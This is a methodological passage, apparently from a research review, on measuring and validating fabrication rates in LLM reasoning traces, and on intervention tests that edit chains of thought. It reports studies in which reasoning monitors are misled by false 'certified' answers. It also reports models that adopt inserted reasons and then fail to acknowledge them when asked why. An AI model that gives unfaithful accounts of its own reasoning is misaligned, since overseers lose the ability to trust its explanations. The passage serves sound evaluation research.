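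Young had no human labels for these traces, so the study can't show which classifier is closest to the truth. Part of the gap reflects the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it, rather than classifier error. Fabrication rates from different judges have the same weakness, so a researcher should run both judges on one shared set of traces before comparing the rates.

### Judges that know the right answer

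Researchers testing whether a judge can find bad reasoning often give it the correct final answer, since their test sets include one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examines how this affects the judge's verdicts.

Three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. The researchers determined whether each of the 237 traces had the right answer and which step, if any, contained the first false statement. Of these traces, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

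Eight monitors then looked for errors. In the *blind* condition, a monitor saw only the question and the trace. In the *unverified* condition, it also saw the correct answer, with a warning that this answer might be wrong. In the *certified* condition, it was told that the same answer was known to be correct, and warned that a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. In a fourth condition, the monitor gave its blind verdict first, then saw the certified answer and could revise its verdict.

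Giving monitors the answer seemed to help a great deal. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 in the blind condition to 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed traces that a monitor flags and the share of sound traces that it passes, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

Nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from traces with wrong answers, where certification raised the share that monitors flagged by 30 percentage points. On the 24 traces with right answers but flawed reasoning, the share fell by 8 points, although with so few traces the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. Across all traces with right answers, the monitors' balanced accuracy in telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning barely changed, going from 0.586 to 0.597.

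A monitor can benefit from the certified answer without reading any of the reasoning. A program that flagged a trace whenever its final answer differed from the certified one would score 0.888 on this data, better than the average certified monitor, but it would miss every error in traces that reach the right answer.

Learning that the answer was right also led monitors to drop correct objections. On the 24 flawed traces, the share of earlier flags that monitors withdrew was 19 percentage points higher in the fourth condition than among monitors that were only asked to reconsider.

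Traces with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so the researchers also kept each trace the same and changed only the answer that monitors were told was correct. They took 82 traces with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that the wrong answer was correct. The share of traces flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors were told the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were told no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor that had been told no answer had identified the exact step where the reasoning went wrong. The same monitor passed the trace in 98 of those cases when told the wrong answer was correct, and in two when told the true answer.

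Conversely, when the researchers certified a wrong answer as correct beside 50 sound traces, flags rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new cases, the monitor flagged a specific step in the middle of the reasoning, although the traces were labeled sound. Strong monitors were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83% of traces with wrong answers when blind and 19% with the false certificate.

False certificates also occur by accident. When the researchers reviewed 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, they judged 16 of the published answers incorrect or physically defective.

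Annotators checking for fabricated details need the documents, but they don't need to know whether the final answer is right. Withholding that information from both human annotators and LLM judges is safer, as is reporting agreement separately for traces with right and wrong answers.

In the same study, agreement depended on the question. The researchers built their labels from two independent sources, physicists and a debate between two language models. The table gives raw agreement between these sources on the traces both covered.

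| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 95.6% |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 79.3% |
| Which step has the first error, when both named one? | 51.4% |

If both sources found errors in 45% of traces, as the final labels do, 79.3% agreement on the second question would give a kappa of about 0.58. The lead author settled the disagreements, which included 16 of the 24 flawed traces with right answers. The final labels also relied on the correct answers, which may have made errors easy to miss in traces that reached them. Most of the errors in those 24 traces did little damage. Eight were in lines of thought the model abandoned or repaired, and only two undermined the argument for the answer. The results for those traces are therefore tentative, but the experiment with swapped certificates doesn't depend on them.

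In the pilot, six annotators also rated each trace's coherence and classified its errors. The same value made up 92% of the coherence ratings, so raw agreement was high but almost uninformative, and the researchers dropped both fields.

### Remove or swap the evidence

A judge can agree with human labels without using the documents. Invented details may differ in style from real ones or be less plausible, and a judge that relies on these cues will do well except when an invented detail is plausible. Researchers can test for this by withholding or changing the documents and checking whether the verdicts change as they should.

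With the Orchard Clinic trace, the correct verdicts would be:

| Claim | Real memo | No memo | Memo that says "opened in 2001" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in 1998 | Supported | Unsupported | Contradicted |
| Ortiz took over as director in 2011 | Supported | Unsupported | Supported |
| Ortiz had been deputy director | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The last row is the same throughout, so a judge that ignored the memo could get it right every time. A control made up entirely of fabricated details would miss this problem, because only claims that the documents support can reveal it. Removing the memo is an easier test to pass than editing it, because an LLM judge may reject everything when there is no document, whereas with an edited memo it has to read the right sentence.

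Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, ran this kind of control on probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of hallucination in a model's internal activity. They compared results when the model processed the answer alone, the question and answer, and the question, documents and answer together. On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe with everything available scored 0.97 on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the score above the baseline:

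share from the answer alone = (score with the answer only − baseline) / (score with everything − baseline)

If half the answers were hallucinated, for instance, the baseline would be 0.5, and the probe would score about 0.88 without access to the question or any document. Some signal depended on the question and documents, but most of the signal that appeared to come from checking against documents had another source.

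The way researchers make false answers probably affects how much the answer alone reveals. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the false answers, probes did almost as well with the answer alone as with the full input. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote both the true and the false answers, the answer alone was much less informative. Magata and Shimomura also shuffled the labels and replaced the answers with meaningless codes, and they concluded that the signal comes from the natural wording of the answers and not from a simple leak in their procedure. A judge tested only on machine-written fabrications may therefore have learned to recognise only that kind.

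A detector can also predict some labels from the question alone. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that published detection scores partly reflect this ability, which doesn't carry over to new kinds of question. Running the detector on only the question is an easy extra control.

For reasoning traces, the final answer is the most obvious shortcut. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors that predict from a model's traces whether it got the answer wrong. In one test, they replaced the final answer in every trace with the correct one. In the other, they deleted the steps that state the answer. Both changes left the reasoning intact, so a detector that assesses reasoning should still tell good traces from bad. The table gives some of the results, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100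 is perfect.

| Detector | Questions and model | Correct answer inserted | Answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Graduate-level science, Gemma-3-27B | 24.3 | 59.0 |
| RACE | Tracking shuffled objects, Gemma-3-27B | 76.2 | 54.7 |
| Semantic negentropy | Competition mathematics, Nemotron-30B | 50.0 | 79.7 |
| TRACT | Graduate-level science, Gemma-3-27B | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| TRACT | Tracking shuffled objects, Nova Pro | 44.6 | 44.6 |

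The scores of RACE, the detector that distils traces to their essential steps, differ widely between the two tests. Its 24.3 means that it tended to rate sound traces as more suspicious than unsound ones. Semantic negentropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, scored exactly 50 in every test with the correct answer inserted, because the answers were identical and there was no variation to measure. This doesn't make the method bad at spotting wrong answers, but nobody should use its score as evidence about the reasoning.

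Zollicoffer and colleagues designed TRACT themselves. It measures features such as hedging words, the length of steps, and how much vocabulary several traces share. Its scores hardly change between the tests, but that was almost certain to happen because TRACT first discards the steps that announce the answer. It never checks a statement against a source, so it would not flag a deputy director invented in a calm, well-organised sentence. The researchers describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. For counting fabricated details, the test with edited documents is more relevant.

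### A validation protocol

The steps below require a list of claims. Both annotators should label the same list, so that kappa measures how well their labels agree and not how they split sentences into claims.

1. *Pilot the guidelines, then set the pilot traces aside.* Two people label a small batch, discuss their differences and revise the guidelines. Any agreement that the study reports should come from traces that played no part in the revision.
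2. *Label blind, and label twice.* Each annotator sees the full supplied context and the trace, but not the other person's labels, the LLM judge's labels, the name of the model, or whether the final answer was right.
3. *Calculate agreement before settling differences.* For each label, publish four counts (both annotators, only the first, only the second, neither) along with kappa. Readers can then see whether a low kappa comes from a rare label, a difference in thresholds or general confusion. Confusion between *fabricated* and *unverifiable* deserves a separate count, because it directly changes the fabrication rate.
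4. *Settle the differences and test the judge.* Compare the judge with the settled labels on traces that nobody used to choose or adjust its prompt. Then repeat the test on some of the same traces with edited documents.
5. *Use a random sample and a sample of hard cases, and report them separately.* Hard cases might be claims on which two judges disagree.

The last step needs both samples because neither is enough on its own. Pradhan and Goley drew their 100 traces at random from about 673,000, so their figures describe typical traces, but the sample contained only three mentions of a conflict of interest. Ramineni and colleagues gave wrong answers 80% of the weight when they sampled traces for human labelling, which gave them more examples of unusual behaviour. But the models they sampled from were wrong on only about 10% of questions, so the judge's agreement with people may be different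 on the 250,976 traces it later labelled. The human agreement on GRACE has a similar limitation because it comes almost entirely from disputed traces.

The random sample also has to be large enough to include more than a few fabricated claims. If 3% of claims are fabricated, a sample of 200 will contain about six, and changing one label could move kappa noticeably. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 30. If labeling that many claims is too much work, the hard cases can show which labels people confuse, and a smaller random sample can at least show whether the judge and the annotators label claims as fabricated about equally often.

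## Turn the labels into a rate

A fabrication rate is the number of fabricated details divided by a total. Agreed labels give annotators the number, but they still have to choose the total. The Orchard Clinic trace contains two fabricated details, and its fabrication rate ranges from 22% to 100% depending on the total they choose.

### Choose the denominator

| Total | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
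| All nine parts of the trace | 2/9 | 22% |
| Factual claims | 2/8 | 25% |
| Factual claims, without the unverifiable one | 2/7 | 29% |
| Sentences | 2/7 | 29% |
| Factual claims, without the copied ones | 2/6 | 33% |
| Factual claims, without copied or unverifiable ones | 2/5 | 40% |
| The same, without valid inferences | 2/3 | 67% |
| Traces with at least one fabrication | 1/1 | 100% |

The right total to divide by depends on what the rate is for. To show how much of a trace to doubt, the rate should cover all factual claims, which gives 25%. A comparison of how well two models recall details should exclude claims copied from the prompt, because otherwise a model that repeats its prompt at length would look more accurate.

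Unverifiable claims are harder to handle because nobody knows which of them are invented. Keeping them in the total, as in the 25% figure, assumes that none of them are. Dropping them assumes that a model invents details equally often whether or not the annotator has a source, which is doubtful if models know less about poorly documented subjects. A study can avoid both assumptions by reporting a range. With F fabricated and U unverifiable claims among N factual claims, the true rate lies between F/N and (F + U)/N, provided the other labels are right. For the Orchard Clinic trace, the range is 2/8 to 3/8, or 25% to 38%.

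The rate for a set of traces also depends on how the study combines them. Suppose one trace has 100 claims, 20 of them fabricated, and another has 10 claims, none fabricated. Pooling the claims gives 20/110, or 18%, while averaging the two traces' rates gives 10%. Pooling gives long traces more weight, so if a model writes longer traces on questions that are hard for it, those questions count more.

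A rate calculated per trace depends on whether it includes traces that make no factual claims. *Thinking to Recall* discards them. If 40 of 100 traces made no factual claims and 30 made at least one false claim, the rate would be 30% with those 40 traces included and 50% without them.

### Choose the traces

The choice of traces can change a rate as much as the choice of denominator. Atmakuru and Goyal used 200 traces per model from each of two datasets, one of trivia questions and one of questions about stories that the models had learned in training but couldn't see. All the traces had right answers to questions that the model sometimes got wrong. An LLM judge labeled every sentence and marked between 27% and 55% of them as hallucinated.

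The researchers had also used these traces to build a collection of the model's hallucinations. If that means each trace had already yielded a hallucination, the selection explains much of the rate on the story questions. Qwen3-4B's 200 story traces contained only 408 sentences, about two each. With at least one bad sentence in every trace, the rate couldn't be lower than 200/408, or 49%, and the published figure is 50%. For the other five models, the minimum would be between 35% and 42%, compared with published rates of 44% to 55%. The trivia traces average about 12 sentences, so selection would matter much less there.

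Sampling only traces with correct answers probably lowers the rate, since Nie and colleagues found fewer unfaithful sentences in those traces. A random sample of everything the model writes on a stated set of tasks avoids both problems.

### From a claim rate to a trace rate

A small rate per claim can produce a large rate per trace. If each claim has a probability p of being fabricated, and the claims are independent, the probability that a trace with n claims contains at least one fabrication is:

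1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a rate of 5% and 30 claims, this is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

| Claims per trace | 1% of claims fabricated | 5% of claims fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% of traces | 40% of traces |
| 30 | 26% of traces | 79% of traces |
| 100 | 63% of traces | 99% of traces |

Claims in a real trace aren't independent. A job title invented in one sentence may come back in later ones, and a question about an obscure person makes every recalled fact in the trace less reliable. Fabrications therefore bunch together in some traces and leave others clean. Suppose 80% of traces have a fabrication rate of 1% and the other 20% have a rate of 21%. The average is still 5%, but only about 41% of traces with 30 claims would contain a fabrication:

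0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 1.00 ≈ 0.41

In the most extreme case, every claim in 5% of the traces would be fabricated and the other 95% would contain no fabricated claims. The formula helps explain why two published rates differ, but a study that reports a trace rate should count the traces that contain fabricated claims.

### Resample whole traces

Bunching also makes a claim rate less certain than the number of claims suggests. Take 100 traces with 30 claims each and a fabrication rate of 5%. The usual formula for 3,000 independent claims gives a 95% confidence interval of 5% ± 0.8 percentage points. With the uneven mixture above, the interval should be ± 1.7 points, because the result depends heavily on how many error-prone traces end up in the sample. If m is the number of claims per trace and r is the correlation between claims in the same trace, the interval widens by a factor of about:

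√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

In the mixture, r is about 0.13 and the factor is 2.2.

A researcher seldom knows r, but a *cluster bootstrap* gives an interval without it. A program draws 100 traces at random from the 100 available, putting each one back before the next draw, so some traces appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates the rate from all the claims in the drawn traces. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model scores, includes this procedure for questions that share a passage and for repeated answers to the same question. Repeated answers are common in studies of traces. If a researcher collects 20 traces per question, all 20 share the question's difficulty, so the program should draw questions instead of individual traces and keep all 20 traces for each question drawn.

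*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, shows the effect in small clusters, with 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Drawing whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the confidence intervals for four models by 11% to 27%, though the ranking stayed the same. Most traces have far more than six claims, so the same correlation would widen their intervals more.

### Correct for the judge's errors

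When an LLM judge supplies the labels, its mistakes can bias the rate, and labelling more claims with the same judge doesn't help. Two numbers describe these mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of fabricated claims that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of other claims that it passes. If t is the true fabrication rate, the judge flags this share of all claims:

observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

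The first term is the fabrications it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for t gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for LLM judges. Studies of LLM judges often measure the share of correct answers instead of the share of errors, which swaps sensitivity and specificity.

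Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. An observed rate of 30% corrects to 0.20/0.70, or 28.6%, so the correction hardly matters. But an observed rate of 12% corrects to 0.02/0.70, or 2.9%. In 1,000 claims, this judge would flag 120. About 29 of the 1,000 would be fabricated, and the judge would flag 23 of them. The other 97 flags would be false alarms.

With this judge, the observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is below one third, and even a model that never fabricated anything would score about 10%. An observed rate below 10% gives a negative corrected rate. Researchers report that as zero, but they may also have underestimated the judge's specificity.

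To estimate the two error rates, people label a *calibration set* of claims that the judge has also labelled. The correction assumes that the people's labels are right, that the judge does better than chance, and that it makes mistakes at the same rates in the calibration set as in the traces being studied. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the last assumption holds, the correction works even when the share of fabricated claims differs between the calibration set and the traces. A calibration set of hard cases probably violates that assumption. For instance, error rates from the disputed traces in GRACE's test set would probably overstate how often a judge makes mistakes on ordinary traces.

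### Carry over the uncertainty

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and dividing by a number smaller than 1 magnifies their uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n claims, t is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. The calibration set has m₁ fabricated claims and m₀ others.

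Suppose the judge labels 3,000 claims, and the calibration set has 100 fabricated claims and 100 sound ones. The observed 30% then becomes 28.6% ± 7.2 points, and the observed 12% becomes 2.9% ± 8.3 points, or from zero to about 11%. Nearly all the uncertainty in the lower rate comes from estimating the judge's specificity, so a calibration set with 180 sound claims and 20 fabricated ones would narrow the lower rate's interval to ± 6.3 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a procedure for choosing the split after a small pilot and adjust the interval for small samples.

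When fabrications are this rare, the judge may not be worth using. If people labelled 200 claims drawn at random from the same traces, without the judge, the interval would be about 2.9% ± 2.3 points.

Another option is to combine the human and judge labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a method called PPI++, which starts with the rate in the human labels and adjusts it according to how much more or less often the judge flags claims in the full set than in the human-labelled sample. It scales the adjustment to reduce the variance, so a poor judge has little influence. In Fiedler's simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, even with weak judges. However, the human-labelled claims have to be representative of the rest, so a set of hard cases won't work.

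The intervals in these examples treat claims as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a way to account for both clustering and judge error. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments on 82 scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 calibration pairs. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program redrew whole papers and calculated the share of similar pairs. It also drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, based on the size of the calibration set, and applied the correction. A study of traces would redraw whole traces instead. It should also redraw whole calibration traces if several calibration claims come from the same trace.

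Comparing two models is riskier than measuring one because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Suppose both models fabricate 10% of their claims. The judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 on the first model's traces and 0.90 on the second's. It will flag 12.5% of the first model's claims and 17% of the second's. A researcher who corrects both figures using the judge's error rates on the second model will get 3.6% and 10%. The correction increases the apparent gap from 4.5 to 6.4 percentage points, even though the true rates are equal.

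Fiedler found differences of this kind on real questions. A judge's quality can be summarized as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. By this measure, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 on biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on those from Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models, the more accurate model appeared clearly worse. Each model therefore needs its own calibration labels, at least until a study has shown that the judge's error rates are the same across the models.

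### Compare published rates

The table below lists rates for reasoning traces and, for contrast, rates from one study of final answers. In that study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database and asked 35 open-weight models about entities and details that the documents don't contain. Any specific answer to such a question is invented, so a program can score it.

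| Study | Models | Task | Rate and unit | Reference | Judge | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmakuru and Goyal | Six open models, up to 30B parameters | Stories learned in training | 44–55% of sentences | The story | One LLM | 200 right-answer traces per model, possibly all with a known hallucination |
| Atmakuru and Goyal | The same six | Trivia | 27–46% of sentences | The judge's own knowledge | One LLM | As above |
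| Pham and colleagues, test set | Eight open models of 7B to 35B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash | Questions that combine several Wikipedia passages | 44–49% of steps | The supplied passages | People | Mainly traces that LLM judges disagreed about |
| Pham and colleagues, training experiment | Three Qwen3 models of 1.7B to 8B, before further training | Wikipedia and logic questions | 22–32% of steps | The supplied passages | Two LLMs, each scoring separately | Not limited to disputed traces |
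| Li and colleagues | One 8B model at four stages of training | Twelve chemistry tasks | 4–35% of claimed functional groups | Molecules and task text | A rule-based program | 16,107 responses per stage |
| Li and colleagues | Chem-R, the third of those stages | Producing a molecule from a description | 35% of traces | As above | A rule-based program | All 3,300 test questions |
| Nie and colleagues | Two models of 1.5B and 1.7B | Questions about news articles | 72% and 94% of traces | The article | One LLM | Right and wrong answers |
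| Roig | 35 open models of 1B to 480B | Questions that the documents can't answer | 1.2% of final answers for the best model with 32,000 tokens of documents, and over 10% for every model tested with 200,000 | The database | A program | Eight runs at each of four randomness settings |

These figures can't be ranked. The 4% for chemistry doesn't mean that chemistry traces are ten times better grounded than traces about Wikipedia passages. The chemistry checker counts only functional groups on a fixed list, so an invented boiling point wouldn't affect the rate. The 4% also comes from a model the researchers had trained with that checker.

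A step in GRACE, however, can contain several claims and fails if any of them is unsupported. If each step had three independent claims, an error rate of 18% per claim would make 45% of steps unfaithful. GRACE also counts a true fact from outside the passages as an error, while the trivia study would count it as correct.

Another weakness of the trivia rates is that the judge labelled these sentences without web search. Atmakuru and Goyal used web search to verify the facts they followed through training, but searching for every sentence would have cost too much. One author checked 200 facts that the judge had called false using web search, and confirmed 98% of them. That check doesn't give the judge's sensitivity or specificity on sentences it labelled without a search, so there is no sound way to correct the rates for its errors.

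Comparisons within one study are safer if every model gets the same questions and the same scoring. With 32,000 tokens of documents and identical settings, Roig measured a fabrication rate of 1.6% for GLM 4.5 and 22.8% for Qwen3 235B-A22B. The Qwen model's rate was 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type, so a two-point difference between models could easily be noise, but the gap between these two models is far too large to be.

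None of these studies gives a rate for the full reasoning traces of a current frontier model. The open models that wrote the traces have at most 35 billion parameters. The only proprietary models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, wrote the short steps with citations that the prompt required. Outside researchers would struggle to measure this rate because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI show customers only summaries of the raw traces.

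Rates from small models are a poor guide to what such a study would find. In GRACE's test set, the three open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters averaged 23.8% unfaithful steps, compared with 43.7% for the five smaller ones. A frontier model may well fabricate much less often per claim, but it may also write much longer traces. At a rate of 0.5% per claim, about 92% of traces with 500 independent claims would contain at least one fabrication.

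## Test whether fabricated details change the answer or later training

A fabrication rate measures how often a model invents details, but not what effect they have. An invented detail can influence the answer, appear in the reasoning without influencing it, or be withdrawn by the model. Telling these cases apart requires changing the detail and running the model again.

### Why correlation can't decide

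Hard questions can link inventions to wrong answers even when the inventions do no harm, which probably explains part of the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found between clean and hallucinated traces. Suppose a model writes 100 traces on easy questions and 100 on hard ones. It invents a detail in 10 of the easy traces and 60 of the hard ones. It answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, whether or not it has invented anything. The results would be:

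with an invented detail: (9 + 18) / 70 ≈ 39% right

without one: (81 + 12) / 130 ≈ 72% right

The gap is 33 percentage points even though the fabricated details had no effect. Comparing traces on the same question removes differences in difficulty, but a bad start may still cause both a fabricated detail and a wrong answer.

A correct answer doesn't show that an invented detail had no effect on it, since the GRACE traces that reached correct answers through unsupported steps may have relied on those steps.

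### Change the detail and regenerate

In an intervention test, the experimenter cuts the trace just after the detail, changes the detail, and has the model write the rest of the trace and the answer. The change can be to delete the detail or to correct it. The experimenter can also take a trace without the detail and insert a false one. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so each version needs many continuations, including the unaltered trace cut at the same point. The effect of a detail is then:

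effect = share of continuations with the outcome when the detail is present − share when it is absent

In sentence (5), the Orchard Clinic model invents a request for a one-word answer. Suppose it gives a one-word answer in 80 of 100 continuations with that sentence and 30 of 100 without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ± 12, so the invented request strongly affects the form of the answer. If the model answers "yes" in 97 continuations with the deputy post and 98 without it, the deputy post has little or no effect on the content.

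An annotator can use the same idea to choose which details to test. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of how stored memories change a model's reasoning, instructs human annotators to find the earliest step that would differ if an inserted item were removed. Repeating or acknowledging the item doesn't count as influence. But an annotator who only reads the trace is guessing what the model would have written, so text regenerated without the item is better evidence.

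An experiment that deletes only one sentence can miss a real effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that experiments on single steps were uninformative because the model could recover the right answer from the remaining steps. If a trace repeats an invented detail five times, deleting one copy leaves four others. The experimenter has to remove the first copy and every later copy derived from it, or cut the trace at the first copy and discard everything after it.

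A cruder test changes the whole trace. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) took 50 correct responses for each pairing of model and dataset, and either replaced the trace with an ellipsis or introduced a mistake that implied the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same despite the mistake, the model probably didn't depend on the written reasoning, so an invented detail in it is unlikely to have caused the answer. Getting the same answer with the ellipsis is weaker evidence, because a model that can answer without a trace may still use one when it has it.

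*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) tested whether models notice edits to their reasoning. It altered the first half of a trace in 50% of cases, then had the model finish the trace and report any suspected change. Accuracy was at best modestly above chance, and often below it. This suggests that models rarely identify inserted text as foreign, though they may react to it without reporting it. Inserting a true sentence of similar length and style is a useful extra control because it shows how much of an effect comes from the interruption alone.

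### False facts inserted into correct traces

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran insertion tests on a large scale. They used nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and kept only problems that every model had solved: 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each model's own correct trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, changed it, and had the same model continue eight times.

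One of the seven changes was to insert an invented fact. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, read the problem and the trace so far and wrote a false mathematical statement that looked helpful, beginning with a phrase such as "I know that" or "I remember that". In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. Qwen wrote that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. The model that received this statement, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, continued "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem.

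The researchers counted a model as having recovered if at least five of its eight continuations ended in the right answer. Recovery was close to perfect in most cases, both for false facts and for other changes. Early insertions did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model did worst.

In a harsher test on the logic problems, they inserted a wrong reasoning step up to five times, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between insertions. Eight of the models still answered correctly in 94% to 99.8% of continuations after one wrong step, and in 85% to 99% after five. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% to 46%. Some of its failures may be unrelated to the insertions, because a model that has solved a problem once can fail on the next attempt.

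Recovering from a false fact makes traces longer. After one was inserted, seven of the nine models wrote traces 11% to 21% longer than their originals, not counting the inserted text. The smallest model's traces grew by 66%, and those of Phi-4-reasoning-plus by 392%. But that model's traces grew by 404% even when the inserted step was correct, so the false fact doesn't explain the increase. For the other models, subtracting the effect of a correct step leaves an increase of about 5 to 17 percentage points for the seven and 52 for the smallest.

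Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences express doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share rose sharply after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers paraphrased a trace without changing its content, the share fell to about 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. But adding the word "Wait" after an inserted false fact raised recovery on the logic problems by only 0.4 to 1.1 points.

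### Corrections inserted into flawed traces

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite test in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* and got what looks like the opposite result. They used questions about RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. RFCs work well here because an annotator can check every claim against the document.

Some questions contained no false statements, but DeepSeek-R1 consistently answered them incorrectly. Others contained three false statements that the model usually failed to correct. One question of the first kind asked which document RFC 3866 had replaced. RFC 3866 is about language tags in a directory protocol, but in its trace the model described it as a standard for email headers. It then recited what it presented as the official web page, including an author and the false title, and concluded that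 RFC 3866 replaced nothing.

The researchers took 40 flawed traces and located the first false statement in each. OpenAI's o3 wrote a correction in the style of the trace, with openings such as "Hmm", and the researchers inserted it before, at or after the false statement. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a much smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, then wrote the rest of the trace. Two experts reviewed each result, and a third resolved remaining disagreements.

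The continuations adopted 71.83% of the corrections, but the answer was free of factual errors in only 22.5% of cases. Earlier corrections had more influence than later ones. The model sometimes accepted a correction and then made a different mistake, and sometimes rejected it and invented something new. With only 40 traces, the true rate of error-free answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 38%.

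### Do the task and the model explain the contrast?

| | von Recum and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Correct traces on problems every model had solved | Flawed traces on questions the model kept getting wrong |
| Change | A false statement | A correction |
| Evidence for the right answer | Mostly in the problem itself | In an RFC that the model couldn't see |
| Model that continues | The one that wrote the trace | A smaller one |
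| Success | The final answer is right | The answer contains no factual errors |
| Result | Near-perfect recovery in most cases | 22.5% corrected |

The continuing model's size alone can't explain the contrast, because both studies used the same 14B model. In the logic test by von Recum and colleagues, that model answered correctly in 98.4% of continuations after one wrong step and in 93.4% after five.

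The task is a better explanation. The false statement about two-digit numbers contradicts the problem, so the model can reject it by rereading the prompt or trying one number. When a model answers a question about RFC 3866, the prompt doesn't contain the facts it needs to check its recall. Even if the model corrected the document's title, it would still need the number of the document that RFC 3866 replaced, and doubting its answer won't produce that number if it never learned it.

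Lu and colleagues' switch from DeepSeek-R1 to a 14B model probably worsened their results. When von Recum and colleagues had models continue one another's traces, recovery depended almost entirely on which model was continuing. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases from traces that the 1.5B model had started. The 1.5B model recovered in 67.1% of cases from QwQ-32B's traces and in 65.3% from its own. A 14B model is likely to know fewer obscure facts than DeepSeek-R1, so some of the new errors may come from gaps in its knowledge. Lu and colleagues did not have the 14B model continue the uncorrected traces, which would have shown how much the corrections helped.

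The results also conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, most continuations reached roughly the same result the model would have reached without the change, with a right answer on problems it could solve and a wrong one on questions it couldn't. Lu and colleagues also inserted false statements into 30 correct traces. In the three cases they describe, the model carried the falsehood into its answer once and dropped it twice.

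A fairer comparison would use one model throughout and judge every answer by the same standard. It would insert both false statements and corrections, on questions the model usually gets right and on questions it usually gets wrong.

### Inserted reasons, and how models explain them

Inserted text has much more influence when the question has no right answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had one item that appeared in nearly every list, such as Albert Einstein for the scientists. They then edited the model's trace, inserting a decision to leave that item out.

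The resolution came with either an *extreme* reason, which was always hatred of humans, or a *plausible* one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The researchers collected 100 responses per question from each model under three conditions, for a total of 45,000 samples. They then asked why the item was missing. An LLM judge counted a reply as an acknowledgement only if it gave the inserted reason and attributed it to the model's own decision.

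| Model | Lists with the expected item: no insertion | After an extreme reason | After a plausible reason | Acknowledged an extreme reason | Acknowledged a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

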